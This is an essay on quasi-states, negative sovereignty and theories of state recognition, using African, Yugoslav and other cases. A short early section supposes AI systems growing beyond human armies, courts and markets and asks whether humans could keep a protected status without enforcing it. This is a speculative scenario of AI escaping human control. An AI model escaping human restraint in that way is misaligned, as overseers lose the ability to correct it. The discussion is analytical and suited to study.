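# Quasi-states and negative sovereignty: survival through recognition, and whether it could protect humans among more capable AI systems

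## Sovereignty, recognition and the question about humans and AI

Sovereignty is the standing that sets a state apart from a province, a company or a rebel army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives its core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority here means a right to command, not just the power to make people comply. It is supreme when nobody inside the territory outranks the holder. The government of Pennsylvania, for example, lacks supreme authority because the constitution of the United States outranks it. Because this authority is territorial, everyone living inside the borders owes obedience, whatever their language or religion and whichever people they belong to.

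Sovereignty means that a government rules inside its country and that foreigners may not interfere with how it rules. International lawyers usually use the word for the second, outward side.

A state can have a recognised right to be free from outside interference even if its government does very little ruling. In *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, the political scientist Robert Jackson (1987) called this right negative sovereignty. It is a legal status, which a state either has or lacks. Positive sovereignty is a government's capacity to rule, defend and provide for its territory. It comes in degrees, and a government has to build it from tax revenue, working offices and soldiers who obey. Jackson called states with the legal status but little of the capacity "quasi-states".

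Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was one of them in the late 1970s. *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) describes how Katangan forces based in neighbouring Angola invaded the copper-rich province of Shaba in 1977 and again in 1978. President Mobutu Sese Seko's army could not stop them either time, and he had to call on Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States to save his regime. In a 1977 speech, Mobutu complained that army officers were diverting supplies meant for front-line soldiers for their own profit. By one estimate cited in the paper, the governing elite misappropriated as much as 60 percent of the national budget each year. Throughout, Zaire remained a full member of the society of states, and its borders did not change.

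The legal status also helped Mobutu in practice. Under the prevailing rules, foreign troops invited by a recognised government do not violate the ban on intervention, so he could lawfully use them in place of the army he lacked.

Recognition is the act by which existing states accept an entity as a state with the rights of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens it to a no-trespassing law. Such a law, if it works, keeps out people who could easily walk in, whereas a high wall keeps out people who cannot climb it. Jackson and Rosberg judged the Transkei, a "homeland" that South Africa's apartheid government had set up for black South Africans, to be as much a state in practical terms as some other territories on the continent. But only South Africa recognised it, so it had none of the rights of a state. Lesotho, a former British territory surrounded by South Africa, had general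 recognition and all of those rights.

Non-intervention is the rule that states may not use force or coercion to interfere in each other's internal affairs. Conventional histories trace it to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, after which European rulers largely stopped invading one another over religion. Some scholars now regard this date as a myth, since much of the system existed before 1648 and many exceptions to it lasted long afterwards.

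International society is the body of states, and organisations formed by states, that accept common rules and decide who belongs. Individuals, private groups and unrecognised governments are not members. No authority above the members enforces the rules, so the rules are effective only as far as members follow them and make each other follow them.

International society has not always been open to weak states. In the late nineteenth century it was in effect a European association, and outsiders could join only if they met what Europeans called a standard of civilisation. Ethiopia and Liberia escaped colonisation, and other governments treated them as states, but European governments regarded the other political systems of sub-Saharan Africa as fit for colonial rule. In *States and Quasi-States*, Jackson (1991) imagines telling a senior Colonial Office official in the London of 1936 that the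 empire would be gone within a few decades. The official has trouble believing it and asks how anyone could grant independence to so many peoples at such different stages of development. By the 1960s governments had largely stopped asking that question, and any former colony that wished to join could do so, however small or poor.

### The Charter of 1945

These rules are written down in the Charter of the United Nations, which governments agreed on in San Francisco in 1945. Three paragraphs of Article 2 matter most here.

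Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality of all its Members". This is equality of legal standing, shown most plainly in Article 18, which gives every member one vote in the General Assembly regardless of population or wealth. The equality does not extend to the Security Council, where five of the fifteen members are permanent and all decisions except those on procedural matters require their concurring votes.

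Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from using or threatening force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state, including non-members.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter restricts the United Nations itself and is not a general ban on intervention. Under it, nothing in the Charter authorises the organisation to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The exception is enforcement under Chapter VII, which the Security Council can use if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council can impose measures such as cutting trade and communications, or use armed force if it judges those measures inadequate. The United Nations therefore cannot intervene in how a government treats its own population unless the Council decides that this treatment threatens the peace.

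The duty of one state not to intervene in another has a separate basis in customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. This mattered in the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a case Nicaragua brought against the United States for arming the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and for mining the country's ports. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about disputes under multilateral treaties. The judges concluded that they could not apply the UN Charter as a treaty, so they decided those claims under customary law instead. By twelve votes to three, they held that the United States had broken its duty not to intervene by "training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying" the contras, and they ordered it to stop and make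 reparation.

So the rule binds even the strongest state, independently of the Charter. But the United States had declined to take part in that phase of the case, and it could have vetoed any Security Council decision to order sanctions or force against it. Nicaragua had a judgment confirming its right but no means of compelling the United States to comply.

### Could humans hold such a status?

Suppose AI systems become so much more capable than humans that human armies, courts and markets no longer restrain them, much as Mobutu's soldiers failed to restrain the Katangans. Suppose also that there are several such systems, that none can overrule the rest, and that they deal with one another under common rules about what each controls and how to settle disputes. They would then form something like an international society, with humans as its weakest party. Could humans keep a recognised status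 in that society if they had no power to enforce it?

Protected human status, as the term is used here, is a recognised standing that would bar AI systems from harming, dispossessing or governing humans without consent, even if humans could not enforce it. Some writers on AI have proposed roughly similar arrangements. The most demanding requirement is that the status hold without human enforcement. As long as people can shut a system down or penalise its operators for what it does, their safety rests at least partly on their own strength. They would have to rely on protected status alone only after losing that strength, as Zaire had to rely on recognition whenever its army gave way.

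The comparison works fairly well in most respects. AI systems take the place of the stronger states, and the rule against harming or governing humans takes the place of non-intervention. Consent plays a similar part in both, since a protected people, like a recognised government, could ask for outside help. The comparison is weaker on who holds the right. In international law a state holds it, and the government acts for the state. Jackson and Rosberg point out that international society does not protect individuals from their own governments. A protected human status might belong to each person separately, or to humanity as a whole through some body that speaks for it, and life under these two arrangements could be very different.

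Weak postcolonial states are an obvious precedent to examine because they were powerless by most measures, yet almost none disappeared. In 1978, 22 African countries had a national income per head below $250. Between 1958 and the summer of 1981, soldiers carried out more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. In 1981 the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda could not claim a monopoly of force inside their own borders, which is the usual sociological test of whether a state exists. Several of these countries could not hold off their own rebels, and most could not have resisted a serious attack by a major power.

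Even so, when Jackson and Rosberg surveyed the forty-odd states of the region in 1982, they found that none had broken up and that no larger neighbour had absorbed one against the will of its recognised government. They credited this mainly to the recognition and restraint of other states. The Gambia came closest to being an exception. An armed rebellion in 1981 forced its government to call in troops from Senegal, and left it insecure enough to agree to a confederation with Senegal. The change was lawful because the government consented. This suggests that a party too weak to defend itself may lawfully sign away part of its status.

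Jackson concluded from the general pattern that, for the first time in modern international history, the basic rules of the sovereignty game arguably favour the weak. He argued that theorists must therefore allow that law and morality can in certain circumstances operate independently of power. A protected status for humans would require this to be possible. If he was right about states, there is at least one case in which strong parties left weak ones in place for reasons other than their ability to resist. But if these states survived for some other reason, such as having nothing worth conquering or the rivalry of the great powers, they are much weaker evidence about humans and AI.

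To be useful, the precedent has to show two things, the first of which is that the status lasts. A count of surviving states is weak evidence by itself, because a rule is tested only when someone stronger wants something and could take it. The best evidence is what a capable neighbour or a great power did when it had a motive to override a weak state's rights. Length of time matters too. At the time of the 1982 survey, the oldest of the new states had been independent for about two and a half decades, while humans living among more capable AI systems would need their protection to last indefinitely.

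The second is that the status is worth having. Non-intervention protects a state from outsiders, but the people inside it may gain a lot or very little from that. Jackson (1991), in the *Introduction* to his book *Quasi-States*, held that negative sovereignty affects human rights and economic development within the states it helps to sustain. Zaire kept its borders under Mobutu while his officials plundered the country. Humans could likewise hold a status that no AI system ever violated and still live badly, for instance if it left them with too little to live on, or at the mercy of whichever humans had the right to speak for the rest.

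## The quasi-state argument: why weak African states persisted

Jackson and Rosberg began their 1982 article by asking why none of the weak states south of the Sahara had broken up or lost territory to a neighbour. These states had suffered coups, and the central governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire had also at some point lost control of large areas to rival organisations. Sudan's civil war lasted from 1956 to 1972 and Nigeria's from 1967 to 1970, while Chad's began in 1966 and was still going on when the article came out.

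The usual sociological test of a state, Max Weber's monopoly of force, cannot explain how weak African states survived. By this test, a rebel army that drives the government out of a region and holds it alone has acquired the essential feature of a state. If several armies fight over a region and none wins lasting control, the region has no state. Katanga, which broke away from the Congo in 1960, and Biafra, which broke away from Nigeria in 1967, each had a monopoly of force over a large territory for an extended period, but neither became a state. In parts of Chad and Uganda no organisation had lasting control, yet other governments still regarded both countries as states.

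A legal definition of the state explained only a little more. Ian Brownlie, a British legal scholar, listed four attributes: a defined territory, a permanent population, an effective government and independence. Jackson and Rosberg found that territory and independence, which other states grant and uphold, had stayed constant in Africa, while population and government, which depend on conditions inside the country, had varied a great deal. Kenya had a more effective government than Uganda, for example, but both states survived. Jackson and Rosberg concluded that juridical statehood (legal status upheld by other states) explained the persistence of African states better than empirical statehood (a government's actual control of its territory and population).

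If every state in the region had the legal status and survived, comparing them cannot show that the status caused their survival. Places that had a working government but no recognition make a better comparison. The kingdom of Buganda declared itself independent in 1960, after realising that Britain would give independence to Uganda as a whole. No state recognised the declaration, and Buganda remained a region of Uganda. Biafra and Katanga also failed to win general recognition, but both also lost on the battlefield, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of recognition alone.

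### The four causes

A legal status lasts only if other governments keep upholding it. Jackson and Rosberg gave four causes for why they did so in Africa.

One was Pan-Africanism, the belief that Africans share a common political cause. It grew out of the experience of colonial rule and aimed to free the continent from Europeans. In practice, this could only be done colony by colony, so nationalist politicians came to see the colonial territories as the embodiment of their revolution, even though Europeans had usually drawn the borders without regard to existing African ones. President Modibo Keita of Mali acknowledged that the colonial system had divided Africa but held that African unity required full respect for the frontiers it left behind. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana wanted a United States of Africa instead, but other leaders gave him almost no support.

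It is hard to tell how much the ideology achieved by itself, because presidents who defended the inherited borders were also protecting their own jobs.

These governments were also vulnerable, which gave them a more self-interested reason to respect each other's borders. Almost all of them faced ethnic groups that straddled a border or wanted their own state, and a hostile neighbour could arm those groups. Each government therefore gained from a general promise to leave borders alone, which they wrote into the rules of the Organisation of African Unity, the association of African governments founded in 1963. Jackson and Rosberg compared this to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that insecure individuals would rather submit to a common ruler than live in freedom and fear. But the African governments had no common ruler and relied on each other to keep the rules.

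Jackson and Rosberg argued that even weak forces could do a lot of damage to weak defenders. Tanzania's army invaded Uganda in 1978–1979 and overthrew the dictator Idi Amin, and Katangan rebels got into Zaire twice. This was their reply to the objection that these states survived simply because their neighbours were too weak to conquer them.

The Ugandan case answers the objection, but it also shows that the rules protected the existence of the state much better than they protected the government in office. Jackson and Rosberg (2008) report in *Soberanía y subdesarrollo*, the Spanish version of their 1985 article, that the Organisation of African Unity and several African leaders sharply criticised Tanzania. The criticism did not save Amin, but Tanzania did not annex any of Uganda, which kept its standing as a state.

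International organisations were the third cause. When African countries became independent, the United Nations, the Commonwealth and many other bodies already existed and were ready to admit them. Membership acknowledged a state's right to be free from interference and gave its government a place to ask for help. It also meant that anyone who attacked a member could expect most other states to condemn the attack. When Somalia seized Ethiopian territory in 1977, the Soviet Union switched its military support from Somalia to Ethiopia. With Soviet and Cuban help, the Ethiopian army drove Somali forces out of the disputed Ogaden region and then stopped at the border.

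Jackson and Rosberg read this as respect for existing frontiers. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to change sides, since Ethiopia was much larger and had a new revolutionary government that wanted Soviet help. The halt at the border is better evidence for their view, because the Ethiopians had the upper hand by then.

### Shaba and the exceptions

The last cause was the reluctance of non-African powers to intervene unless a government invited them. The most striking example of what they did when invited is the rescue of Mobutu in Shaba, formerly Katanga, the province that had tried to secede in 1960. The invasions of 1977 and 1978 were an exceptionally good opportunity to break up the state, because Zaire's army had been beaten and the province was rich in copper. But the Organisation of African Unity backed Mobutu, and none of the foreign governments that came to his aid tried to detach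 the province or recognise a new Katanga.

Shaba shows that outsiders could keep a state whole after its own army had failed. It is weaker evidence that they did so out of respect for the rules. Mobutu was an ally of the West in the Cold War, and the invaders came from a country whose government depended on Cuban soldiers and Soviet arms. Western governments might well have rescued him even without a rule of non-intervention, though the rules clearly gave the rescue legal backing.

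Several cases in which a stronger state wanted to override the rules are more informative. South African troops repeatedly entered Angola to attack guerrillas fighting for Namibia's independence, and they raided Mozambique at least once. Rhodesia's white minority government sent forces into Zambia and Mozambique. In 1970 Portuguese soldiers and African collaborators raided Conakry, the capital of Guinea. Jackson and Rosberg attribute these attacks to the attackers' position as international outcasts.

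This explanation would be circular if breaking the rules had made these three states outcasts, but most governments already condemned them for colonialism or white minority rule. If fear of condemnation restrains strong states, a government that everyone already condemns, or that believes it is fighting for survival, has much less reason to hold back.

South Africa is probably the hardest test of the argument. In their 1985 article, Jackson and Rosberg had no doubt that it could occupy parts of neighbouring countries with relative impunity, but they argued that this would bring it more opprobrium and no recognised title. South Africa did raid its neighbours without annexing them, but it may not have wanted their land. Its government was assigning black South Africans to nominally independent homelands and had little reason to acquire millions of new black subjects.

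Two French interventions did not fit the pattern, because France was not an outcast. In 1964 French troops restored the government of Léon M'Ba in Gabon after a coup. In 1979 they overthrew the government of the Central African Republic and imposed a new one. Jackson and Rosberg acknowledged both as exceptions but defended the first on the grounds that France had an agreement to protect M'Ba, and the second on the grounds that other African states had apparently given tacit consent or even asked for it.

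The defence is stronger for Gabon, where the government had agreed to French protection in advance. In the Central African Republic, the neighbours consented to the intervention, but the government that the French removed did not. If the neighbours' consent is enough, a weak state's protection depends partly on whether its ruler still has allies.

### Negative and positive sovereignty

Jackson extended the argument from Africa to the Third World in his 1987 article and his 1990 book. He took his main distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), which separates negative liberty, or freedom from interference by other people, from positive liberty, or being one's own master. Jackson applied this distinction to states, defining negative sovereignty as the right to be left alone and positive sovereignty as the capacity to govern.

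*A New Sovereignty Regime* (1991), a chapter of the book, uses the Gold Coast, a British colony that became independent as Ghana in 1957, to illustrate that a country is either fully sovereign in law or not sovereign at all. The colony was not sovereign because its constitution was part of the British Empire's. It became fully sovereign at independence, when its constitution was no longer part of a larger one. A new state therefore had full legal sovereignty from its first day, however few officials or soldiers it had.

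In a note to the 1987 article, Jackson described the same gap as one between entitlement and empowerment. He thought that empowerment had more often come first historically. International society can grant entitlements by a vote, but Jackson stressed in the book that building a working state is a slow domestic process.

He also argued that weak states had once risked losing their independence to stronger ones, but under the new rules they could cite their weakness as a reason for other countries to assist them. He compared quasi-states to international protectorates, which stay out of contests of power because others have agreed to leave them alone.

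Jackson thought the rules had come to favour weak states, which put him at odds with a long tradition of thought. In *Quasi-States and International Theory*, Jackson (1991) recalled the British scholar Martin Wight's view that classical international theory is above all a theory of survival. There is no government above states, so each must in the end depend on itself to survive. Quasi-states survived even though they could not depend on themselves.

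By 1987, obvious counterexamples included the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, the American bombing of Libya in 1986, and the Soviet Union sending its army into Afghanistan in 1979. Jackson answered that a group of eastern Caribbean states had asked for the intervention in Grenada, and that most of the world, including many NATO members, condemned it anyway. He classed Libya as another outcast that would not follow the rules in its dealings with other states. He noted that Moscow claimed the Afghan government had invited it in, although Moscow had evidently installed that government.

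These answers show that even superpowers felt they had to justify themselves, but not that the rules stopped anyone. The Afghan case also exposes a loophole in the requirement of consent, since a strong enough intervener can install a government that will invite it in.

### Resolution 1514 and independence without preparation

Many African states had legal status without much capacity because, around 1960, governments stopped making capacity a condition of independence. The colonies had been more like local councils than states, and their administrations had never needed much capacity. In the 1930s fewer than 1,400 officials governed Nigeria's 20 million people, according to the figures that Jackson and Rosberg collected. The colonies had small armies to put down rebellions rather than defend borders, because the European powers had agreed on the borders among themselves and could send reinforcements.

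Most officials therefore expected independence to take decades. In 1954 a United Nations mission reported that Tanganyika, the mainland of today's Tanzania, could be independent in twenty years, but it took only seven. In 1956 a Belgian administrator shocked his contemporaries by suggesting that the Congo could be independent in thirty years, and Belgium granted independence after four.

The UN General Assembly put the new principle in writing on 14 December 1960, when it adopted Resolution 1514, the *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*. Its third paragraph states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored the resolution, and some of them, such as Chad, Gabon and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), had become independent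 only that year.

In the debate, Britain argued for treating each territory according to its circumstances. It pointed out that 29 of the territories under its administration had fewer than a million people each, and 14 of these had fewer than 100,000. Australia made a similar case about eastern New Guinea, where it said the physical difficulties were unique. The Soviet Union, by contrast, wanted every colony to be independent by the end of 1961, but the Assembly rejected this by 47 votes to 29, with 22 abstentions. The resolution itself passed by 89 votes to none, though the main colonial powers did not endorse it. Britain, France and the United States were among the nine delegations that abstained.

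The sixth paragraph, which matters just as much for the survival of weak states, declares any attempt to disrupt the national unity and territorial integrity of a country incompatible with the UN Charter. Guatemala proposed stating explicitly that self-determination could not impair a state's territorial integrity, but withdrew the proposal when Indonesia replied that the sixth paragraph already covered the point. The right to independence that even an unprepared colony could claim therefore did not extend to a region that wanted to leave the new state.

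Most of the move to African independence was already under way when the resolution passed, so the resolution did not cause it. During the 1950s, Britain had stopped tying independence to the capacity for self-government, starting in West Africa, and France gave up almost its entire African empire in 1960. The resolution turned this practice into a stated doctrine, which made it much harder to go back to asking whether a country was ready.

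### The European sequence in reverse

In Europe, rulers had mostly gained recognition only after defeating their rivals at home and holding off their rivals abroad. They built armies, courts and tax offices because they needed them to survive, and those who fell behind lost their territory to stronger neighbours. By the 1985 article's count, the number of independent political units fell from about 200 in 1648 to fewer than 50 in 1900, of which only about twenty were European.

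African governments received recognition first and were supposed to build the capacity to govern afterwards, but they did not have to build it to keep their independence. Jackson and Rosberg concluded that theories drawn from European history would be misleading when applied to Africa, because those theories explain a state's survival by conditions inside its borders. They also noticed that Africa had a fairly orderly system of states with a lot of violence inside them, whereas Western scholars were used to thinking of order within states and conflict between them.

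Jackson and Rosberg thought that without juridical statehood, strong African states would have expanded at the expense of weak ones, some secessionists would have won recognition, and outside powers would have picked sides in these conflicts. Some countries might have become semi-colonial clients or even colonies again. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture. Most governments might instead have found conquest too difficult, since they already struggled to control the territory they held.

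### Eritrea and South Sudan

Later events have tested the argument. In 1982 Jackson and Rosberg judged that movements for self-determination inside existing African states were unlikely to make further legal progress. In 1985 they added that no important power would recognise a breakaway territory unless the government it was leaving had recognised it first. One of their examples was Eritrea, where separatists had by then controlled important territory for a quarter of a century without recognition.

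In May 1991 the Eritrean rebels captured Asmara, the region's main city, while their allies overthrew the Ethiopian government in Addis Ababa. The new Ethiopian government accepted a referendum on Eritrean independence. Eritreans voted for independence almost unanimously in April 1993, and the United Nations admitted Eritrea the following month. In Sudan, after decades of civil war, a 2005 peace agreement promised the south a vote on secession. Almost 99 percent of voters chose independence in January 2011. South Sudan became a state that July, with Sudan's recognition, and joined the United Nations within days.

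The 1982 prediction was wrong, but the condition from 1985 held up well. Both new states got general recognition only after the government they were leaving had agreed. That agreement came after long wars, and in Eritrea's case from a government that owed its power partly to the Eritrean rebels' victory. Control on the ground helped to produce the consent that created these states, which gives military force a larger role than Jackson and Rosberg had allowed, though a less direct one than Weber's definition would suggest.

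South Sudan also departs further from the old pattern. Eritrea had been a separate Italian colony, so its independence restored a colonial border. Sudan had been a single colony, and its division created a new international border.

The prediction that neighbours would not absorb weak states has held up better, even in Zaire. Rwanda and Uganda backed the rebellion that drove Mobutu from power in 1997, and from 1998 their armies occupied large parts of the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, as Zaire was by then called. They took minerals and sponsored rebel administrations, but neither annexed any territory. The borders stayed the same, as they had when Uganda's ruler was overthrown in 1979.

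## How recognition makes a state, or fails to

Eritrea and South Sudan joined international society only after other governments had accepted them as states. Lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century about the legal effect of this acceptance, called recognition. Under the declaratory theory, a state exists as soon as it meets certain factual tests, and recognition only acknowledges this. Under the constitutive theory, recognition creates the state as a legal person, which can hold rights of its own.

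Both theories pose some difficulty for a weak state. Under the declaratory theory, it can exist without recognition but must have a government. It can exist with hardly any government if the constitutive theory is right, but other states then decide whether it exists.

### The declaratory theory

The factual tests usually come from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty between governments in the Americas. Brownlie took his four attributes of a state (territory, population, government and independence) from Article 1, which describes independence as the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under Article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition, and it may defend itself and make its own laws before anyone has recognised it. Under Article 4, a state's rights do not depend on its power to enforce them, which is very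 close to Jackson's negative sovereignty. The American republics wrote this rule down more than 25 years before most African colonies became independent.

The breakup of Yugoslavia was a prominent test of the theory. In November 1991 Lord Carrington, who chaired the European peace conference on Yugoslavia, asked an arbitration committee under Robert Badinter, the head of France's Constitutional Council, to consider a dispute between the republics. Serbia held that some republics were seceding from a Yugoslavia that would continue without them. Other republics held that Yugoslavia was disintegrating and that all six republics were its equal successors.

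In Opinion No. 1, which Pellet reprinted in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* (1992), the committee treated the existence or disappearance of a state as a question of fact and the effects of recognition as "purely declaratory". It found that the federal institutions no longer represented the republics, and that neither the federal nor the republican authorities could make ceasefires hold. It concluded that Yugoslavia was in the process of dissolution.

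Although the committee stated its test of effective power only for federations, its opinion is hard to reconcile with the African cases. Chad's government had also lost control of much of its country, and nobody concluded that Chad was dissolving. One difference is that four of the six Yugoslav republics had by then backed independence or sovereignty.

Recognition depended less on the facts. In December 1991 the European Community's members set conditions for recognising the republics. The committee advised that Slovenia and Macedonia met all of them, that Croatia fell short on minority rights, and that Bosnia-Herzegovina did not yet qualify because it had not held a referendum. In January 1992 the Community recognised Slovenia and Croatia but withheld recognition from Macedonia because Greece objected to its name. Woźnica (2025) asks whether the committee did more than make what the governments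 needed politically look semi-judicial. A defender of the declaratory theory could reply that Macedonia was a state all along and lacked only normal relations with its neighbours.

The standard objection to the declaratory theory is that it misclassifies too many cases, in both directions. Zaire and Chad remained states with very little effective government, while some territories with effective governments do not count as states. *The Sustainability and Future of Unrecognized Quasi-States* (Kolstø 2006) surveyed these territories, which Kolstø, unlike Jackson, called "quasi-states". Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises, worked relatively well, but Greek Cypriots had three to four times its income per head. Non-recognition probably explains part of the gap. Kolstø found that foreign firms are wary of such places because contracts made there might not be binding internationally, and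 because the state that claims the territory might shut the firms out of its larger market.

### The constitutive theory

Early European writers saw little need for recognition. Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist, held that a king's sovereignty did not depend on the approval of other kings or anyone else outside his realm. Crawford (2006), in *The Creation of States in International Law*, traces the constitutive theory to the nineteenth century, when lawyers began to base international law on the consent of states. If states owe only what they have agreed to, a new state has no rights against them until they accept it. The American lawyer Henry Wheaton thought that a new state could rule at home without recognition but needed it to take full part in the society of nations, and that every other state was free to refuse it.

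Lassa Oppenheim, whose 1905 treatise became a standard work, held that a state becomes an international person "through recognition only and exclusively". He also called the formation of a new state a matter of fact, not of law, as Green notes in *The Creation of States as a Cardinal Point* (2022). The two statements are compatible if a state can exist as a fact before it has any rights.

The main difficulty with the idea that recognition makes a state is that governments disagree, so the same territory would be a state for some and not for others. Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, asks how many states would have to recognise it, and whether a state that refused could lawfully annex it. Practice suggests that it could not. Several Arab governments that do not recognise Israel have long accused it of breaking humanitarian law, which would make no sense if Israel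 had no legal existence for them.

The United Nations Charter requires applicants for membership to be states already, which counts against the proposed solution of letting UN admission settle for everyone whether an entity is a state. The two Koreas also waited some 43 years for admission, and few people would say that neither was a state in the meantime.

Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge international lawyer, offered a more careful version in 1947. He called statehood that varies with the observer a "grotesque spectacle", but he thought somebody had to decide whether a new community met the tests for statehood, which were often difficult to apply. Existing states had to decide because there was no impartial body to do so. He therefore argued that they had a legal duty to make that decision and to recognise any community that qualified.

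Critics replied that governments do not behave as if they had such a duty. Lauterpacht's version also has a logical problem, because if states must recognise every community that qualifies, a community's claim comes from qualifying and not from recognition. Crawford concludes that this is the declaratory theory in another form. But Lauterpacht's practical point still holds, because there is still no impartial body to judge newcomers, and the governments that judge them often have interests at stake.

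### Crawford's answer

In the subtitle of *The Constitutive Versus the Declaratory Theory of Recognition* (2005), Stefan Talmon asked whether there is no third possibility (*tertium non datur?*). James Crawford, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought there was one. He argued that a state is a legal status that rules attach to certain circumstances, which makes it more like a treaty than a physical object such as a chair. On this view, neither the facts alone nor the wishes of other governments make a state.

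Effective government is still the ordinary test of statehood, but Crawford thought other rules modify it, including the right of peoples to self-determination and the ban on acquiring territory by force. Tests such as stable government can be almost nominal in some circumstances and strict in others. This helps explain why the Congo became a state in 1960 with so little capacity to govern. Its people had a right to independence, and no rival had a better claim to the territory.

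He also separated two things that governments do when they recognise a state. They express the view that it is a state, which is evidence but does not settle the question. They also say they are willing to exchange ambassadors and sign treaties, which they are free to refuse. A state that does not recognise its neighbour must still respect the neighbour's basic rights and may not invade it.

This is probably the best account of the law, but it is less reassuring for a weak state than it seems, because the governments that apply the rules for statehood have their own interests in the result. Crawford himself conceded that calling Taiwan or Somaliland a state is of little value if nobody will deal with it as one.

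### Transkei, Lesotho and Rhodesia

South Africa declared the Transkei independent in 1976. The UN General Assembly called the declaration invalid and asked all governments to deny the territory recognition. The Transkei had a population, a government and more land than Lesotho, so a simple declaratory theory does not easily explain why it was not a state. Its reliance on South African money is weak evidence that it was not truly independent, because Lesotho also depended heavily on South Africa, which surrounds it.

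The constitutive theory gets the general result right, though it implies that the Transkei was a state for South Africa. It also doesn't explain why other governments refused to recognize the Transkei. Jackson and Rosberg attributed the difference to how the two territories became independent. South Africa had no right to create a state on its own, whereas other governments had accepted and even encouraged Britain's withdrawal from its African colonies. Crawford's rules explain the refusals. The Transkei was part of apartheid, and its "independence" took South African citizenship away from millions of black people, many of whom lived outside it.

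Jackson and Rosberg expected the Transkei to last only as long as apartheid, and South Africa reabsorbed it in 1994. Lesotho still exists, but international recognition did not protect its government. In January 1986 South Africa imposed a trade blockade on Lesotho, and within weeks Lesotho's own soldiers overthrew the prime minister.

Rhodesia is a harder case for the view that capacity makes a state. Its white minority, about one person in twenty, declared independence from Britain in 1965 under Ian Smith. The new government had courts, tax offices and an army that could raid neighbouring countries, and it was more effective than most governments in the region. The Security Council called on all states not to recognise it, and no state recognised it, not even South Africa. In 1960, Resolution 1514 had ruled out lack of preparation as a reason to delay independence. Rhodesia was well prepared,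 but most of its people had no say in the decision to declare independence.

Crawford's approach explains the refusal to recognise Rhodesia as a response to a breach of self-determination. This explanation risks circularity, because lawyers infer such rules partly from the refusals that the rules are supposed to explain. The risk is smaller for Rhodesia because governments had voted for the principle of self-determination before the case arose. Smith's government survived for about fourteen years without recognition and gave way only after sanctions and a long guerrilla war.

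### Palestine after September 2025

Palestine is roughly the reverse of Rhodesia, with wide recognition and little control. When about 140 states had recognised it, a commentary in Bofax, a German series on international law, judged this about the most support any international cause could then attract. The commentary asked whether recognition by so many states must weaken the declaratory theory. In September 2025 Britain, France, Canada, Australia and several others also recognised Palestine, bringing the total to about 157 of the UN's 193 members.

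These decisions changed very little in the territory itself. The Palestinian Authority administered only parts of the West Bank and had not governed Gaza since 2007, and Israel controlled the borders. Palestine therefore had a weak claim to statehood on a strict reading of the Montevideo tests. Under the constitutive theory, it became a state for Britain that month but not for the United States. Crawford's approach allows a lenient test of government where a people has a right to self-determination, as in the Congo, but does not settle how lenient when another state holds most of the territory.

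Recognition by a large majority of states is not enough for UN membership either. The Security Council must recommend a new member, and the United States vetoed a recommendation for Palestine in April 2024. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had admitted Palestine in 2011, but Crawford points out that such agencies do not have to apply the general test of statehood.

### Recognising a government

Sovereign rights belong to the state rather than its government, so a state keeps its territory and its membership of international society even when other states refuse to deal with its rulers.

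The main test for a government is secure control of all or most of the country. William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States, applied it as arbitrator in the *Tinoco* case of 1923. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica and held it for thirty months. Britain had never recognised his government, but later brought claims based on concessions that government had granted. Taft held that non-recognition is usually evidence that a government lacks control, but that it carries less weight when other states withhold recognition because of how the rulers came to power. He found that Tinoco's regime had been the government because it had controlled the country.

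In 1980 Britain stopped formally recognising governments, partly because people took recognition for approval. It made an exception in 2011, during the Libyan civil war, when it certified the rebels' National Transitional Council as Libya's legitimate government. Control of Libyan money in English banks could then pass from Muammar Gaddafi to the council. Other states can therefore decide who spends a country's money by choosing which government to recognise, even when nobody disputes that the country is a state.

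### Who decides, and whether they can change their minds

Any party that survives through recognition depends on tests that others set and can change. European governments once asked whether a state was "civilised", the UN General Assembly decided in 1960 that a lack of readiness should not delay independence, and the European Community in 1991 asked new states to guarantee minority rights. In the United States, the federal government decides which tribes to recognise. New tests mostly apply to new applicants, which gives a great advantage to parties that are already recognised, such as Chad, which was never asked to qualify again.

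Under Article 6 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, recognition of a state is "unconditional and irrevocable". Recognition of a government is less secure. Crawford writes that other states can always withdraw it as a political matter, but legally need a change of circumstances to justify doing so. In 1971 the UN General Assembly transferred China's seat from the government on Taiwan to the one in Beijing, and most states that still recognized the government on Taiwan soon recognized Beijing instead. China remained a member throughout, but about fifteen million people on Taiwan had a working government that could no longer represent them at the UN.

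Even the recognition of states is less permanent in practice than Article 6 implies. Dozens of governments recognised the Sahrawi Republic, and many later withdrew or suspended their recognition. The republic claims Western Sahara but, by Kolstø's account, controlled less than a third of it in 2006. After Yugoslavia broke up, Serbia and Montenegro claimed the seat it had held as a founding member of the United Nations, but the General Assembly refused and made them apply as a new member.

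Ethiopia fared worse. Italy conquered it in 1936, and Emperor Haile Selassie, in exile, sued in London for money owed to his state. He won at first, because Britain still regarded him as the lawful sovereign. Before the appeal, Britain recognised the King of Italy as sovereign of Ethiopia. The Court of Appeal applied that recognition retroactively, and the emperor lost the money. He returned to power in 1941 only because British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out.

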